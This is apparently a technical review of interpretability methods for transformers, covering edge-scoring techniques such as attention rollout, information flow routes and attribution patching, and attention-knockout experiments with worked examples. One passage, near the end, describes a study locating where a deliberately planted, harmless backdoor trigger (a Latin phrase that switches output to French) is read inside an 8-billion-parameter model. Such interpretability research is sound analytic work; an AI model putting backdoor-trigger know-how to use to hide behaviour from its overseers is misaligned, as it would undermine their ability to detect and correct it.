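In editing, a trace is best used to suggest candidates, which one can then compare by editing each of them. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing on Gemma-2-2B, where the gap between freezing the MLPs and freezing attention was largest in layers 3 to 10. It also tested eight candidate ranges of layers by editing the same 1,000 facts in each.

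Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same weakness in a different setting. They began with the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose outputs best distinguished truthful from false answers. A standard edit to these heads made the model more truthful, and the same edit to randomly chosen heads usually did not. But when they optimised the edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. For five of these, editing the single head was as effective as fine-tuning the whole model, though none of the five had been good at distinguishing truthful answers from false ones.

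## Ranking candidate edges before testing them

A sweep over layers and positions can show that information about Beats Music reaches "by" between layers 20 and 30, but many edges could have carried it. One could test every edge in those layers for a five-word input, but a 1,000-token input has 24 million attention edges across the 48 layers of GPT-2, even if all heads in a layer count as one.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 component edges in GPT-2 small, with separate edges into the query, key and value inputs of its 144 heads. Patching them one by one takes a separate run for each edge on each prompt pair. At the level of single neurons, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers therefore give every candidate a score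 that takes little compute, then experiment only on those with the highest scores.

### Attention weights as evidence

The easiest score to compute is the attention weight, since the model already calculates it. If the weight is near zero, the head copies almost nothing along that edge on this prompt. A large weight is weaker evidence that the head copies a lot, because the copied vector, $x_j W_V W_O$, may be tiny. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5. Multiplying each weight by the length of its copied vector corrects for this with little extra computation, but it doesn't show whether the added vector affects the prediction.

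Some positions also receive a lot of attention regardless of which token is there. Researchers call such a position, usually the first in the text, an attention sink. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found one while measuring how average attention falls with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, attention to a token 95 positions back was 87 percent lower than to one five positions back, but at 100 positions it jumped to 3.7 times the five-position level. Their sampling happened to place the first token of the text at that distance, so they excluded it from the analysis.

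Dangal and Shakya also recount an older debate, mostly about text classifiers, over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that changing the weights often hardly affects a classifier's predictions. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that this does not rule out every use of the weights as explanation.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

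In deeper layers, a weight on "owned" no longer means that the model reads only the word "owned", because the vector there may already contain information from "Music". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input tokens. Both average the weights over all heads in a layer and then account for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward. If $W$ is the matrix of averaged weights and $I$ the identity matrix, the corrected matrix is

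$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Suppose a two-layer model processes the three tokens "Music owned by". "Music" can attend only to itself, so its corrected weight is always 1. The calculation also needs the following rows, whose weights are invented.

| Reading position | Attention to Music, owned, by | Corrected weights |
|---|---|---|
| "owned", layer 1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| "by", layer 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
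| "by", layer 2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |

Three routes lead from the input "Music" to "by" after layer 2. Attention rollout treats each corrected weight as the proportion of information passed on, so it multiplies the weights along each route and adds the results. Attention flow treats the weights as capacities, so a route can carry only as much as the edge with the smallest capacity.

| Route from "Music" | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Product (rollout) | Minimum (flow) |
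|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at "Music", then moves to "by" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Moves to "owned", then to "by" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Moves to "by" and stays there | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.28 | 0.5 |

The same calculation gives "owned" a rollout score of 0.24 and a flow score of 0.4, and gives "by" itself 0.48 and 0.6. In the raw weights of layer 2, "owned" receives three times as much attention as "Music", but both corrected scores rank "Music" higher because much of the information that reaches "by" through "owned" came from "Music". The rollout scores add up to 1, but the flow scores do not, since each one is the most that could arrive from that token alone. Adding the minima works here only because the three routes share no edge. In deeper models, routes overlap, so a maximum-flow algorithm is needed to avoid counting any capacity twice.

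Abnar and Zuidema tested the scores on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The improvement almost disappeared on a pretrained sentiment classifier, where they compared the scores with input gradients instead and all three methods had correlations of 0.09 to 0.14 in the last layer.

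Both models could attend in either direction. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a language model with a causal mask, the scores will favour the first tokens. The first position in our three-token prompt, "Music", attends only to itself, so any score that reaches it in the backward trace stays there. If every position spread its attention evenly over the tokens available to it through 48 layers, rollout would assign more than 99.99 percent to "Music", although the weights don't favour it. Rollout and flow also leave out the copied vectors and the MLPs, so they describe how attention could mix the tokens but not what the model moved.

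### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, score the vectors that each edge adds instead of the attention weights. Every vector in the residual stream is a sum, $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, and a term counts as important if it lies close to the total:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\right)$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of a vector's absolute values. Dividing each term's proximity by the sum of all proximities gives its importance.

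Suppose the new vector at "by" is $(4, 3)$, the sum of $(4, 1)$ from the old vector at "by", $(1, 2)$ from "Music" and $(-1, 0)$ from "owned". The sum has an L1 length of 7, and the three terms are at L1 distances of 2, 4 and 8 from it. Their proximities are therefore 5, 3 and 0, and their importances are 0.625, 0.375 and 0. The term from "owned" has zero importance even though it lowers the first coordinate from 5 to 4, so the formula misses edges that work against the result.

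For an attention edge, the term is the attention weight times the transformed source vector, computed separately for each head. The full algorithm works backwards:

1. Start with the final vector at the last position.
2. Compute the importance of every edge that leads directly into it, including the residual stream and the MLP.
3. Keep the edges whose importance exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04.
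4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the vectors at the other ends of those edges, until the trace reaches the input embeddings.

This method needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt, so it works for any prediction. But each importance measures only the contribution to the next vector in the chain. The trace starts from the whole final vector, not from the score of "Apple", so the routes would be the same if we asked why the model ranked "Google" second. The calculation also holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out any influence through queries and keys.

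On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of heads that earlier patching studies had found, but also included several that were active on almost every prompt. These general-purpose heads disappeared from the routes when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for a contrasting prompt with three different names. Their method took about 5 seconds for a batch of 50 prompts. They compare this with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automatic search that patches edges one after another, but they took that figure from the original ACDC paper rather than testing the two methods side by side.

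Ferrando and Voita also used their routes to question the choice of corrupted prompts. In the greater-than task, a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should give a number above 41. The original patching study corrupted the prompts by changing the last two digits of the start year to "01". Ferrando and Voita found that the relevant heads were just as active on those prompts, which makes sense because a war that began in 1701 cannot have ended in 1700. The same heads became less important when the start year ended in "00", and they conclude that patching results depend on the template.

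Their evidence for this is indirect because they compared routes without rerunning the patching. A head can be equally active on two prompts and still write different things, such as "later than 41" and "later than 01". Patching would detect that difference, so the original result with "01" may still be correct. The contrast does show that "01" isolates which years the model allows, while "00" comes closer to removing the need for a comparison.

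### Estimating a patch from its gradient

If a good corrupted prompt exists, one can estimate the effect of patching directly. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching for this purpose. Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the clean prompt and $z_u'$ its output on the corrupted one. Patching the edge from $u$ to a later component $v$ changes the input of $v$ by $\delta = z_u' - z_u$ and leaves everything else that reads from $u$ alone. For a measure $M$, such as the logit difference, a Taylor expansion gives

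$$M(x_v + \delta) - M(x_v) = \delta^{\mathsf T}\nabla_v M + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta + \dots$$

where $x_v$ is the clean input of $v$, $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the measure with respect to that input, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Edge attribution patching keeps only the first term:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u' - z_u)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_v M$$

Scoring all the edges takes three passes through the model instead of 32,491 patched runs. A forward pass on each of the two prompts gives all the outputs, and one backward pass through the clean run gives all the gradients. Each edge's score can then be calculated as a dot product.

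The estimated scores are often inaccurate. In a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions, Syed and colleagues compared the scores with the effects of actual patching and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27. On average, the scores made edges look about twice as important as they were. Even so, keeping the highest-scoring edges recovered previously published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Running ACDC on only those edges improved the result further. The scores can therefore be useful for making a shortlist even if they are unreliable as measurements.

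The most damaging errors occur where the gradient is close to zero. Suppose the measure equals the attention weight on one of two positions, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the difference between their attention scores. In the clean run $s$ is 6, so the weight is 0.998 and barely responds to small changes in $s$. In the corrupted run $s$ is −2.

| Method | Change in the measure |
|---|---|
| Actual patch | −0.88 |
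| Gradient at the clean value | −0.02 |
| Average gradient at five points between the two values | −0.78 |

The clean gradient misses nearly the whole effect. Averaging gradients along the way from one value to the other, a technique called integrated gradients, recovers most of it. Hanna and colleagues combined this with edge attribution patching in a method they call EAP-IG:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u' - z_u)^{\mathsf T}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

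In the sum, $z$ and $z'$ are the input embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The method runs the model on $m$ blends of the two and averages the gradients. Five steps are enough in practice. Averaging also avoids a problem with using the KL divergence from the clean run. This divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero and ordinary edge attribution patching would give every edge a score of zero.

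Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They kept a limited number of edges, fed corrupted values through all the others, and measured how much of the model's performance survived. When the model chose between "is" and "are", the edges selected by the simple gradient preserved none of its performance until 1,000 were kept. With 100 or 200 edges, the selection contained no connected route from input to output. It lacked the edge from the embedding to the first MLP, which EAP-IG ranked highly.

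EAP-IG scores correlated with actual patching at above 0.8 on every task, always more strongly than simple gradient scores did. But EAP-IG did not order the full list of edges better than the simple gradient, and agreed more closely with patching only among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a shortlist. Neither method was good enough on the task with John and Mary. With the logit difference as the measure, the edges they selected preserved at most about 0.6 of the model's performance, while edges chosen by actual patching soon exceeded 0.8.

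### Finding and correcting bad estimates

Kramár and colleagues identified a second reason why gradient estimates miss important components. A component may affect the answer both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. If the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, the true total is 0.2. If only the indirect effect is overestimated by 10 percent, it becomes −1.98 and the estimated total falls to 0.02. To fix this, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When the blocked layer lies on one of the cancelling routes, the effect through the other route is no longer cancelled.

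One fix for attention weights that barely respond to small changes is to recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for what comes after it. In Pythia-12B, this corrected the rankings of many queries and keys that the gradient alone had placed far too low.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that such local repairs are not always enough. They compared gradient estimates with actual patches for 14 combinations of model and task, on models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error was 7 to 69 percent of the range of true effects. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the neuron's own activation function barely correlated with the curvature that caused the error. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the patch. This does not contradict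 the results of Kramár and colleagues for queries and keys, which feed directly into a softmax.

Zhang and Wang compute the second term of the Taylor expansion, which takes one extra backward pass per component. Its size relative to the first term also serves as a warning:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta|}{2\,|\delta^{\mathsf T}\nabla M|}$$

A value of $\tilde R$ near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In GPT-2 small, a layer 4 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th in importance by actual patching but 27th by gradient. Its $\tilde R$ was 1.32, and adding the second term moved it up to 12th. The correction can also overshoot. On the John and Mary task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22 to 47 percent because the change $\delta$ was too large for a single expansion. Splitting the change into five steps reduced the error to 18 percent.

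Another remedy is to use a few real patches to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that the errors on a given prompt tend to have the same sign. They patch a small sample of neurons, take the median error and add it to every estimate they have not checked. They use the remaining computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. The gain also held in a 32-billion-parameter model. However, both methods found about the same share of the ten most important neurons, so the correction helps more with estimating the size of effects than with identifying the top few neurons.

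*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) still needs only three passes but replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that distributes the output backwards using a fixed rule for each type of layer. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the John and Mary task, this raised the correlation with actual patching from 0.006 to 0.956. Some of the rules treat attention weights as constants, so RelP can still miss effects that work by redirecting attention.

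All of these repairs apply to heads, neurons or whole sublayers rather than edges, and they depend on a corrupted prompt. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a corrupted prompt by comparing gradients across paraphrases of the same prompt and looking for directions they share. On twelve tasks in two small models, its ranking of heads and MLP matrices roughly matched or beat edge attribution patching. Without a corrupted prompt for contrast, though, researchers cannot choose to trace the company's name and leave out the question about its owner.

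### Scoring each position separately

The original version of edge attribution patching gives each edge between components one score for the whole prompt. The score sums the effects at all positions, so it doesn't separate a head's effect at "Music" from its effect at "by". *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) showed that this distorts the ranking in two ways.

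Summing an edge's scores over positions can underrate the edge, because positive and negative scores cancel. An edge with a score of 5 at one position and −4 at another has a sum of 1, so it ranks below an edge with a single score of 2. To measure how often this matters, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task twice, once by summing the signed scores and once by summing their absolute values. The two rankings differed in 17.1 percent of the top 1 percent of edges. In a control that applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data, only 3.9 percent differed. Summing can also overrate an edge that has a small effect at many positions, since ten scores of 0.5 add up to more than a single score of 4. Replacing the sum with the largest value over positions changed 17.5 percent of the top 1 percent, compared with 3.6 percent in the control.

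Their method scores each position separately and includes the attention edges between positions. For a head that reads from "Music" at "by", it replaces one ingredient at a time with its value from the corrupted run:

- the value at "Music", which changes what the head copies
- the key at "Music", which changes how well the position matches
- the query at "by", but only in the score for "Music"

The method then recomputes the head's output exactly and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output, so only the effect on the rest of the model is an estimate.

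The head from the worked example near the start of this report had a key of 2 and a value of 2 at "Music", and it wrote 1.24 at "by". Suppose a different company name gives a key of 1 and a value of 1, and that the logit difference rises by 3 for each unit the head writes. Patching the value alone, which changes the information the head copies, lowers the output to 0.58, for a score of −2.0. Patching the key alone, which changes where the head attends, reduces the weight on "Music" from 0.665 to 0.422 and the output to 0.69, for a score of −1.7.

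Averaging these scores over many prompts requires positions to mean the same thing in each one. Haklay and colleagues use the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to define shared labels. From samples of the prompts, it generates three sets of labelled spans and merges them into one, which must fit at least 80 percent of the samples. It then labels every prompt, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject.

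The labels improved when the language model was also given the tokens that had large gradients in the model under study. In the greater-than task, it put all four digits of the start year into one span without the gradient information, but separated the last two digits with it, as human researchers had done. Selecting edges with these labels reproduced the studied model's answers about as well as using human labels, and required far fewer edges than a selection that ignored positions. The method still adds signed scores within a span, so positive and negative scores can cancel out in long spans.

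### From a shortlist to a test

Which score to use depends on the kind of edge and on whether there is a good corrupted prompt.

| Purpose | Suitable score | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| See what one head copies, and from where | Attention weight times length of the copied vector | Whether anything later uses it |
| Explore a single prediction without a corrupted prompt | Information flow routes | Opposing edges and the steering of attention |
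| Rank component edges for a behaviour with paired prompts | EAP-IG | Differences between positions |
| Rank attention edges between particular tokens | Position-aware scores | Errors in the gradient after the head |
| Rank heads or neurons in a large model | Attribution patching, with correction where $\tilde R$ is high | Which edges connect them |

Raw attention is useful for generating ideas. Rollout and flow add little to a search in a language model unless they are corrected for the causal mask. When it is unclear which score to use, it makes sense to compute two that are based on different assumptions and look at the edges where they differ. *CircuitKIT* (2026) is a software library that includes edge attribution patching, two variants that use integrated gradients or a related idea, and ACDC, so users can check one method's results against another's.

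Gradient scores taken at the clean run approximate the effect of noising one edge at a time. Like single-edge noising, they miss OR structures, in which any one of several edges is enough to preserve the output. Even perfectly accurate scores would leave these edges off the shortlist, but testing edges jointly can find them.

Dangal and Shakya tested a different kind of plausible hypothesis, about relay tokens, which are positions that pick up information from one token and pass it to another. Articles, prepositions and punctuation marks are so frequent in English that they could form a chain of relays across a sentence. Tests on OPT-1.3B gave some support for this. At 16 of 21 distances, replacing prepositions with line breaks hurt the prediction of a later word more than replacing the same number of content words did.

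If these function words help because other positions attend to them, increasing that attention should make them more helpful. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention score of every function word before the softmax, in all heads and layers. At the strongest setting, average attention to function words five positions back rose by 16 to 24 percent. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance, and LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at short distances and got worse at longer ones, for a net effect close to zero.

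Inserting new commas at likely clause boundaries did less damage than inserting random words. In GPT-2, the commas lowered the probability of a word up to 80 tokens later by 0.007, while the random words lowered it by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of what the model computes at their positions, not because of how much attention they receive.

The test refutes the simple inference that more attention leads to a better prediction, but it does not rule out relays. Dangal and Shakya used only two random seeds for each LLaMA model, and they confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens. Raising attention in every head at once may also disrupt heads that do other things, which could hide a benefit in the few heads that do use relays. To find out whether a particular function word passes on information, one would have to block the edges into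 and out of it.

Kramár and colleagues propose a routine that works with any of these scores. They go down the ranked list and actually patch each candidate, which removes those that only looked important. They then patch random subsets of the remaining components to look for any that the score missed. If even large subsets have little effect, a strong component is unlikely to be among them. A subset may also contain two heads that back each other up, so this check may expose a route that no single patch would reveal.

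## Blocking attention edges to see what the prediction needs

A high attribution score makes an edge worth testing, but it does not show that the prediction depends on that edge. Attention knockout tests this by blocking attention from chosen positions to other chosen positions in chosen layers and measuring how the prediction changes. Geva and colleagues introduced the method to study factual recall. If the probability of "Apple" falls sharply when "by" can no longer attend to "Beats Music" in layers 20 to 28, the intact model probably relies on information that moves between those positions in those layers.

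### The procedure

A knockout requires four choices: the positions that do the reading, the source positions they may no longer read from, the heads, and the layers. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, write it as a change to the attention mask. They studied models that answer questions about videos with sound, but the formula applies to any transformer:

$$M_{ij}^{\ell} = -\infty \quad \text{for all } i \in T,\; j \in S,\; \ell \in \mathcal{L}$$

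Here $T$ contains the reading positions, $S$ the source positions and $\mathcal{L}$ the layers. As with the mask on later tokens, the blocked weights become exactly zero. All other edges stay open. (The vocabulary varies between papers: Geva and colleagues call the reading position the source and the position it reads from the target.)

The experimenter then slides a window of $k$ neighbouring layers through the network:

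```
for each prompt that the model completes correctly:
    p_base = probability of the predicted token, nothing blocked
    for centre in 0 .. L-1:
        window = the k layers around centre
        run the model, and in every layer of the window:
            for each chosen head h, reader i and source j:
                score[h][i][j] = -infinity    # before the softmax
        p = probability of the same token
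        change[prompt][centre] = (p - p_base) / p_base
plot the average change against centre
```

If blocking lowers a probability from 0.40 to 0.16, the relative change is −60 percent. It makes sense to record the logit difference as well. In the 48-layer GPT-2, testing one pair of position groups takes 48 blocked runs per prompt.

Knockout is easier to set up than patching because it needs no corrupted prompt, but it is less specific. Blocking attention from "by" to the subject removes all the information "by" could get from it, including information unrelated to ownership.

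### How blocking changes the remaining weights

Suppose the prompt begins with a few words before the subject, and a head at "by" gives 0.60 of its attention to the subject, 0.30 to the first token of the text and 0.10 to "by" itself. Blocking attention to the subject removes the 0.60, and the softmax divides the other two weights by the remaining 0.40, which raises them to 0.75 and 0.25. The block therefore also makes the head attend two and a half times as much to the other two positions.

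An alternative is to set the subject's weight to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights at 0.30 and 0.10. Setting the subject's value vector to zero for this reader has the same effect on the head's output. The two kinds of intervention can give quite different results. Let each value be a single number, 2 for the subject and 1 for "by", and consider two possible values for the first token:

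| Intervention | Weights (subject, first, "by") | Output if the first token's value is 0 | Output if it is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Mask the subject's score | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Zero the subject's weight | 0, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Replace the subject's value with 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

In the first case, masking lowers the output by 1.05 and zeroing lowers it by 1.20. In the second, masking has the larger effect, 1.50 against 1.20. If $a$ is the total weight on the blocked sources, $v_S$ their average value and $v_R$ the average value of the remaining sources (both weighted by attention), the changes in the head's output are

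$$\Delta_{\text{mask}} = -a\,(v_S - v_R), \qquad \Delta_{\text{zero}} = -a\,v_S$$

The effect of masking depends on how the blocked sources differ from the ones that receive their attention weight instead. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) makes the same point about removing tokens from a long context. Rescaling the remaining weights can keep the output close to the original when the kept and discarded values have similar averages, but it can also increase the error.

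These formulas describe one layer, and later layers can reverse which intervention has the larger effect. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares masking and value zeroing, both applied to the beginning-of-text token, in a model that controls a robot. Masking changed the attention sublayer's output more on average, but it changed the robot's final action less from all 15 starting states tested.

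Geva and colleagues wrote that zeroing values has effectively the same blocking effect as their knockout. Both methods remove the same content, but their effect sizes are not interchangeable, so a study should use one method throughout.

### Variants and the questions they answer

| Variant | Question |
|---|---|
| Mask the score | Can the prediction survive without this connection if the head reads more from elsewhere? |
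| Zero the weight or value | How much does the source's usual contribution matter? |
| Substitute the key and value from a corrupted prompt | Does the difference between the two prompts cross this edge? |
| Remove stored keys and values | Does any later reader still need this token? |
| Block one head | Does this head's reading matter while the other heads can still read? |
| Block all heads | Does the information have to pass directly between these positions in these layers? |
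| Block from a layer to the end | Has the model finished reading by this layer? |
| Block from the first layer up to a layer | Can the later layers still do the reading? |

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced value zeroing to measure how much one token's vector depends on another. The argument for value zeroing is that it removes only a token's content and leaves the attention pattern in that layer unchanged, whereas deleting the token from the input also changes the queries and keys, and therefore the whole pattern.

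Substitution goes further by supplying realistic content. The reader at "by" receives the key and value that the subject would have had with another company's name, while every other reader still receives the original ones. In the table of outputs above, replacing the value 2 with 1 lowers the output by 0.60, half as much as removing it, because the two companies share half of that value. As with the position-aware scores, one can substitute the value alone or both the key and the value. Like patching, substitution requires a second prompt of the same length.

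### One head or all heads

Geva and colleagues blocked every head at once, so no other head in the same layer could take over. This makes the method suitable for testing whether information has to pass between two positions. Blocking heads one at a time can show which heads carry the information, but it takes many more runs.

Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, found a cheap way to estimate the single-head effects in models that describe images. They measure how much a head's reading from the image raises the score of the next word, as read out from the vector directly after that head's layer. Let $A_j$ be the head's attention weight on source $j$, $G_j$ the gradient of the score with respect to that weight, and $\bar G$ the attention-weighted average of all the gradients. The estimated drop from blocking a set $R$ of sources is

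$$\Delta(R) \approx \frac{\sum_{j\in R} A_j\,(G_j - \bar G)}{1 - \sum_{j\in R} A_j}$$

The denominator accounts for the growth of the remaining weights. In the numerical example, if the score equals the head's output and the first token has value 0, the gradients are the values 2, 0 and 1, and their weighted average is 1.30. The formula gives $0.60 \times (2 - 1.30)/0.40 = 1.05$, exactly the drop from masking. In each of six real models, the median rank correlation between the estimates and exact knockouts was at least 0.999. This accuracy applies to the score just after the head's own layer, so it does not show how later layers respond.

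To test that, Wahba and colleagues took the heads with the highest estimated drop for each word (71 of 1,024 for "sheep") and blocked all of them from reading the image at the last position. On two image collections, this reduced the probability of the object word to between 17 and 81 percent of its original value, depending on the model and the collection. Since blocking that many heads might damage any prediction, they also blocked equally many random heads as a control, which changed the log-probability by at most 0.04, or about 4 percent of the probability. Blocking heads chosen by their total attention to the image had at most 37 percent of the effect of blocking those chosen by estimated drop.

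### Removing stored keys and values

When a language model generates text, it usually caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Deleting a token's entries from one layer of this cache blocks that layer's attention edges from the token to every position processed after the deletion.

If a token's key and value are overwritten with zeros instead of deleted, the token still receives attention, because its score is 0 and the exponential of 0 is 1. *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens* (2026) points out that a visible zero vector adds 1 to the softmax denominator and shrinks all the other weights. The size of this effect depends on the scores. For example, weights of 0.60 for the subject and 0.30 and 0.10 for two other tokens could come from exponentials of 6, 3 and 1. Zeroing the subject's key would then change the weights to 0.20,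 0.60 and 0.20. But the same original weights could come from exponentials of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. In that case, the zeroed key would take 0.96 of the attention, and because its value is also zero, the head would have almost no output.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, zeroed stored entries to study a harmless backdoor. Their 32-layer model has 8 billion parameters, and its developers trained it to switch from English to French after a particular nine-token Latin phrase. The measure was the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. Kulumba and colleagues zeroed the keys and values of the trigger tokens in three ways:

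- **One layer at a time.** Layers 0 and 17 stood out as critical.
- **From layer 0 forward.** The model stayed with English however many further layers they included.
- **From the last layer backward.** Zeroing only late layers had no effect. As the range grew towards the middle of the network, the French signal weakened gradually until it reached layer 17.

The clearest result comes from the backward sweep, which shows that the final layers no longer need to read the trigger tokens because the last position already holds the signal. Consistent with this, a separate test found that damaging the vectors of the first eight trigger tokens from layer 28 onward had no effect.

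The result for layer 0 is harder to interpret. Zeroing stored entries affects every position that attends to them, so the trigger tokens also lose access to one another. Patching showed that the last position picks up the trigger mainly in layers 3 to 7. The damage at layer 0 may therefore come from disrupting an earlier step, in which the trigger tokens combine into words, rather than from changing what the last position reads there. Blocking only the last position from reading the trigger would distinguish between these explanations. The result for layer 17 is also uncertain, because removing that layer's attention output did not reliably stop the switch to French.

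Suharitdamrong and colleagues used ordinary masking to test whether a 36-layer model had finished moving information from video and sound into the text tokens by layer 31. They blocked all text tokens from attending to the video and sound from that layer to the end. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 42.5 percent with the block and 42.2 percent without it, even though the last token's attention to the video rises sharply at layer 31. Such a small change can mean that the information had already reached the text tokens or that the answers never depended on it. We can conclude that the transfer was complete only if blocking attention from an earlier layer does affect accuracy.

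### Choosing the window

If attention from "by" to the subject is blocked only in layer 25, information about the subject may still reach "by" in layer 24 or 26. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, a little under a fifth of each network. They repeated the experiment with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. The same two critical points appeared almost every time, an earlier one for the relation and a later one for the subject.

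The exception was the single-layer window in GPT-2, where blocking the relation made no significant difference at any layer. Someone who tested only single layers might have concluded that the prediction does not depend on "by" attending to "is owned". Geva and colleagues suggest that several layers process the relation, so blocking it at one layer has little effect.

Wider windows produced larger drops because they block more edges and leave the model less able to process its input. The drops in two curves can therefore be compared only if both use the same window width.

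Suharitdamrong and colleagues compared windows of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 layers. With one or three layers, the curves were shallow and noisy. With eleven, the drop spread over too many layers to show where the reading ended. Seven and nine both gave clear curves. They chose seven partly because nine layers would have covered almost a third of their larger models, which have only 28 layers, compared with 36 in the smaller ones.

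### Reading a critical point off the curve

A critical point appears as a dip in the curve for one pair of position groups. Blocking has little effect before the dip, because later layers can still read the source, or after it, because the reading position already has the necessary information. The dip should be clearly deeper than the changes caused by blocking other edges in the same layers, and it should remain when the width of the window changes moderately.

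The window always blurs the curve. Suppose information moves from the subject to "by" only in layer 25. A nine-layer window includes that layer whenever its centre lies between layers 21 and 29, so the dip is nine layers wide. Now suppose layers 24, 25 and 26 could each supply the information alone. Blocking has an effect only if the window covers all three, which happens for centres from 22 to 28, so the dip is seven layers wide. The two dips look almost the same, but blocking one layer at a time produces a deep drop at layer 25 in the first case and no drop in the second.

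It is better to report the range of layers covered by the most damaging windows than the centre of the single most damaging one. If the curve stays flat, the prediction does not need that direct connection within any one window, but the information may still travel through a relay token or through the same connection in other layers. A deep drop does not prove that the prediction needs information from the blocked token, because blocking an attention sink can hurt the prediction whatever token is there.

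### A complete protocol: names against descriptions

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) combined window sweeps, control edges, code checks and a separate set of test questions to study Laya, a 28-layer model with 421 million parameters that chooses between given answers. Laya's input contains a text, a question and several options, each with a short name and a one-sentence description. A marker token stands before each option, and the model scores the option from the vector at its marker. Laya is an encoder, so tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

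Earlier studies had found that such models follow an option's name even when the description contradicts it. To measure this, Khan and colleagues moved every name to the next option's description. For a customer message about a payment, the name "billing" might then precede the description of technical problems. The shortcut rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the option with the right name and the wrong description. A version of the model that they had fine-tuned had a shortcut rate of 66.9 percent on a sample of 320 questions.

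The questions came from four sets of options. Khan and colleagues used departments and topics to select heads and layers for closer study, then tested the results on hardware failures and sentiment. They blocked eight kinds of edges in all heads, using windows of four layers that moved two layers at a time. The following results are for the two test sets, where the shortcut rate without a block was 75.0 percent:

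| Reading tokens | Source tokens | What the block tests | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | Its own option's name | Does the marker read the name? | 19.4% (layers 14–17) |
| Marker | Its own option's description | Does it read the description? | 90.6% (layers 14–17) |
| Marker | The text | Does it read the text directly? | 76.2% (layers 14–17) |
| Marker | Other options | Does it compare the options? | 71.9% (layers 14–17) |
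| Marker | The question | Does it read the question? | 75.0% (layers 14–17) |
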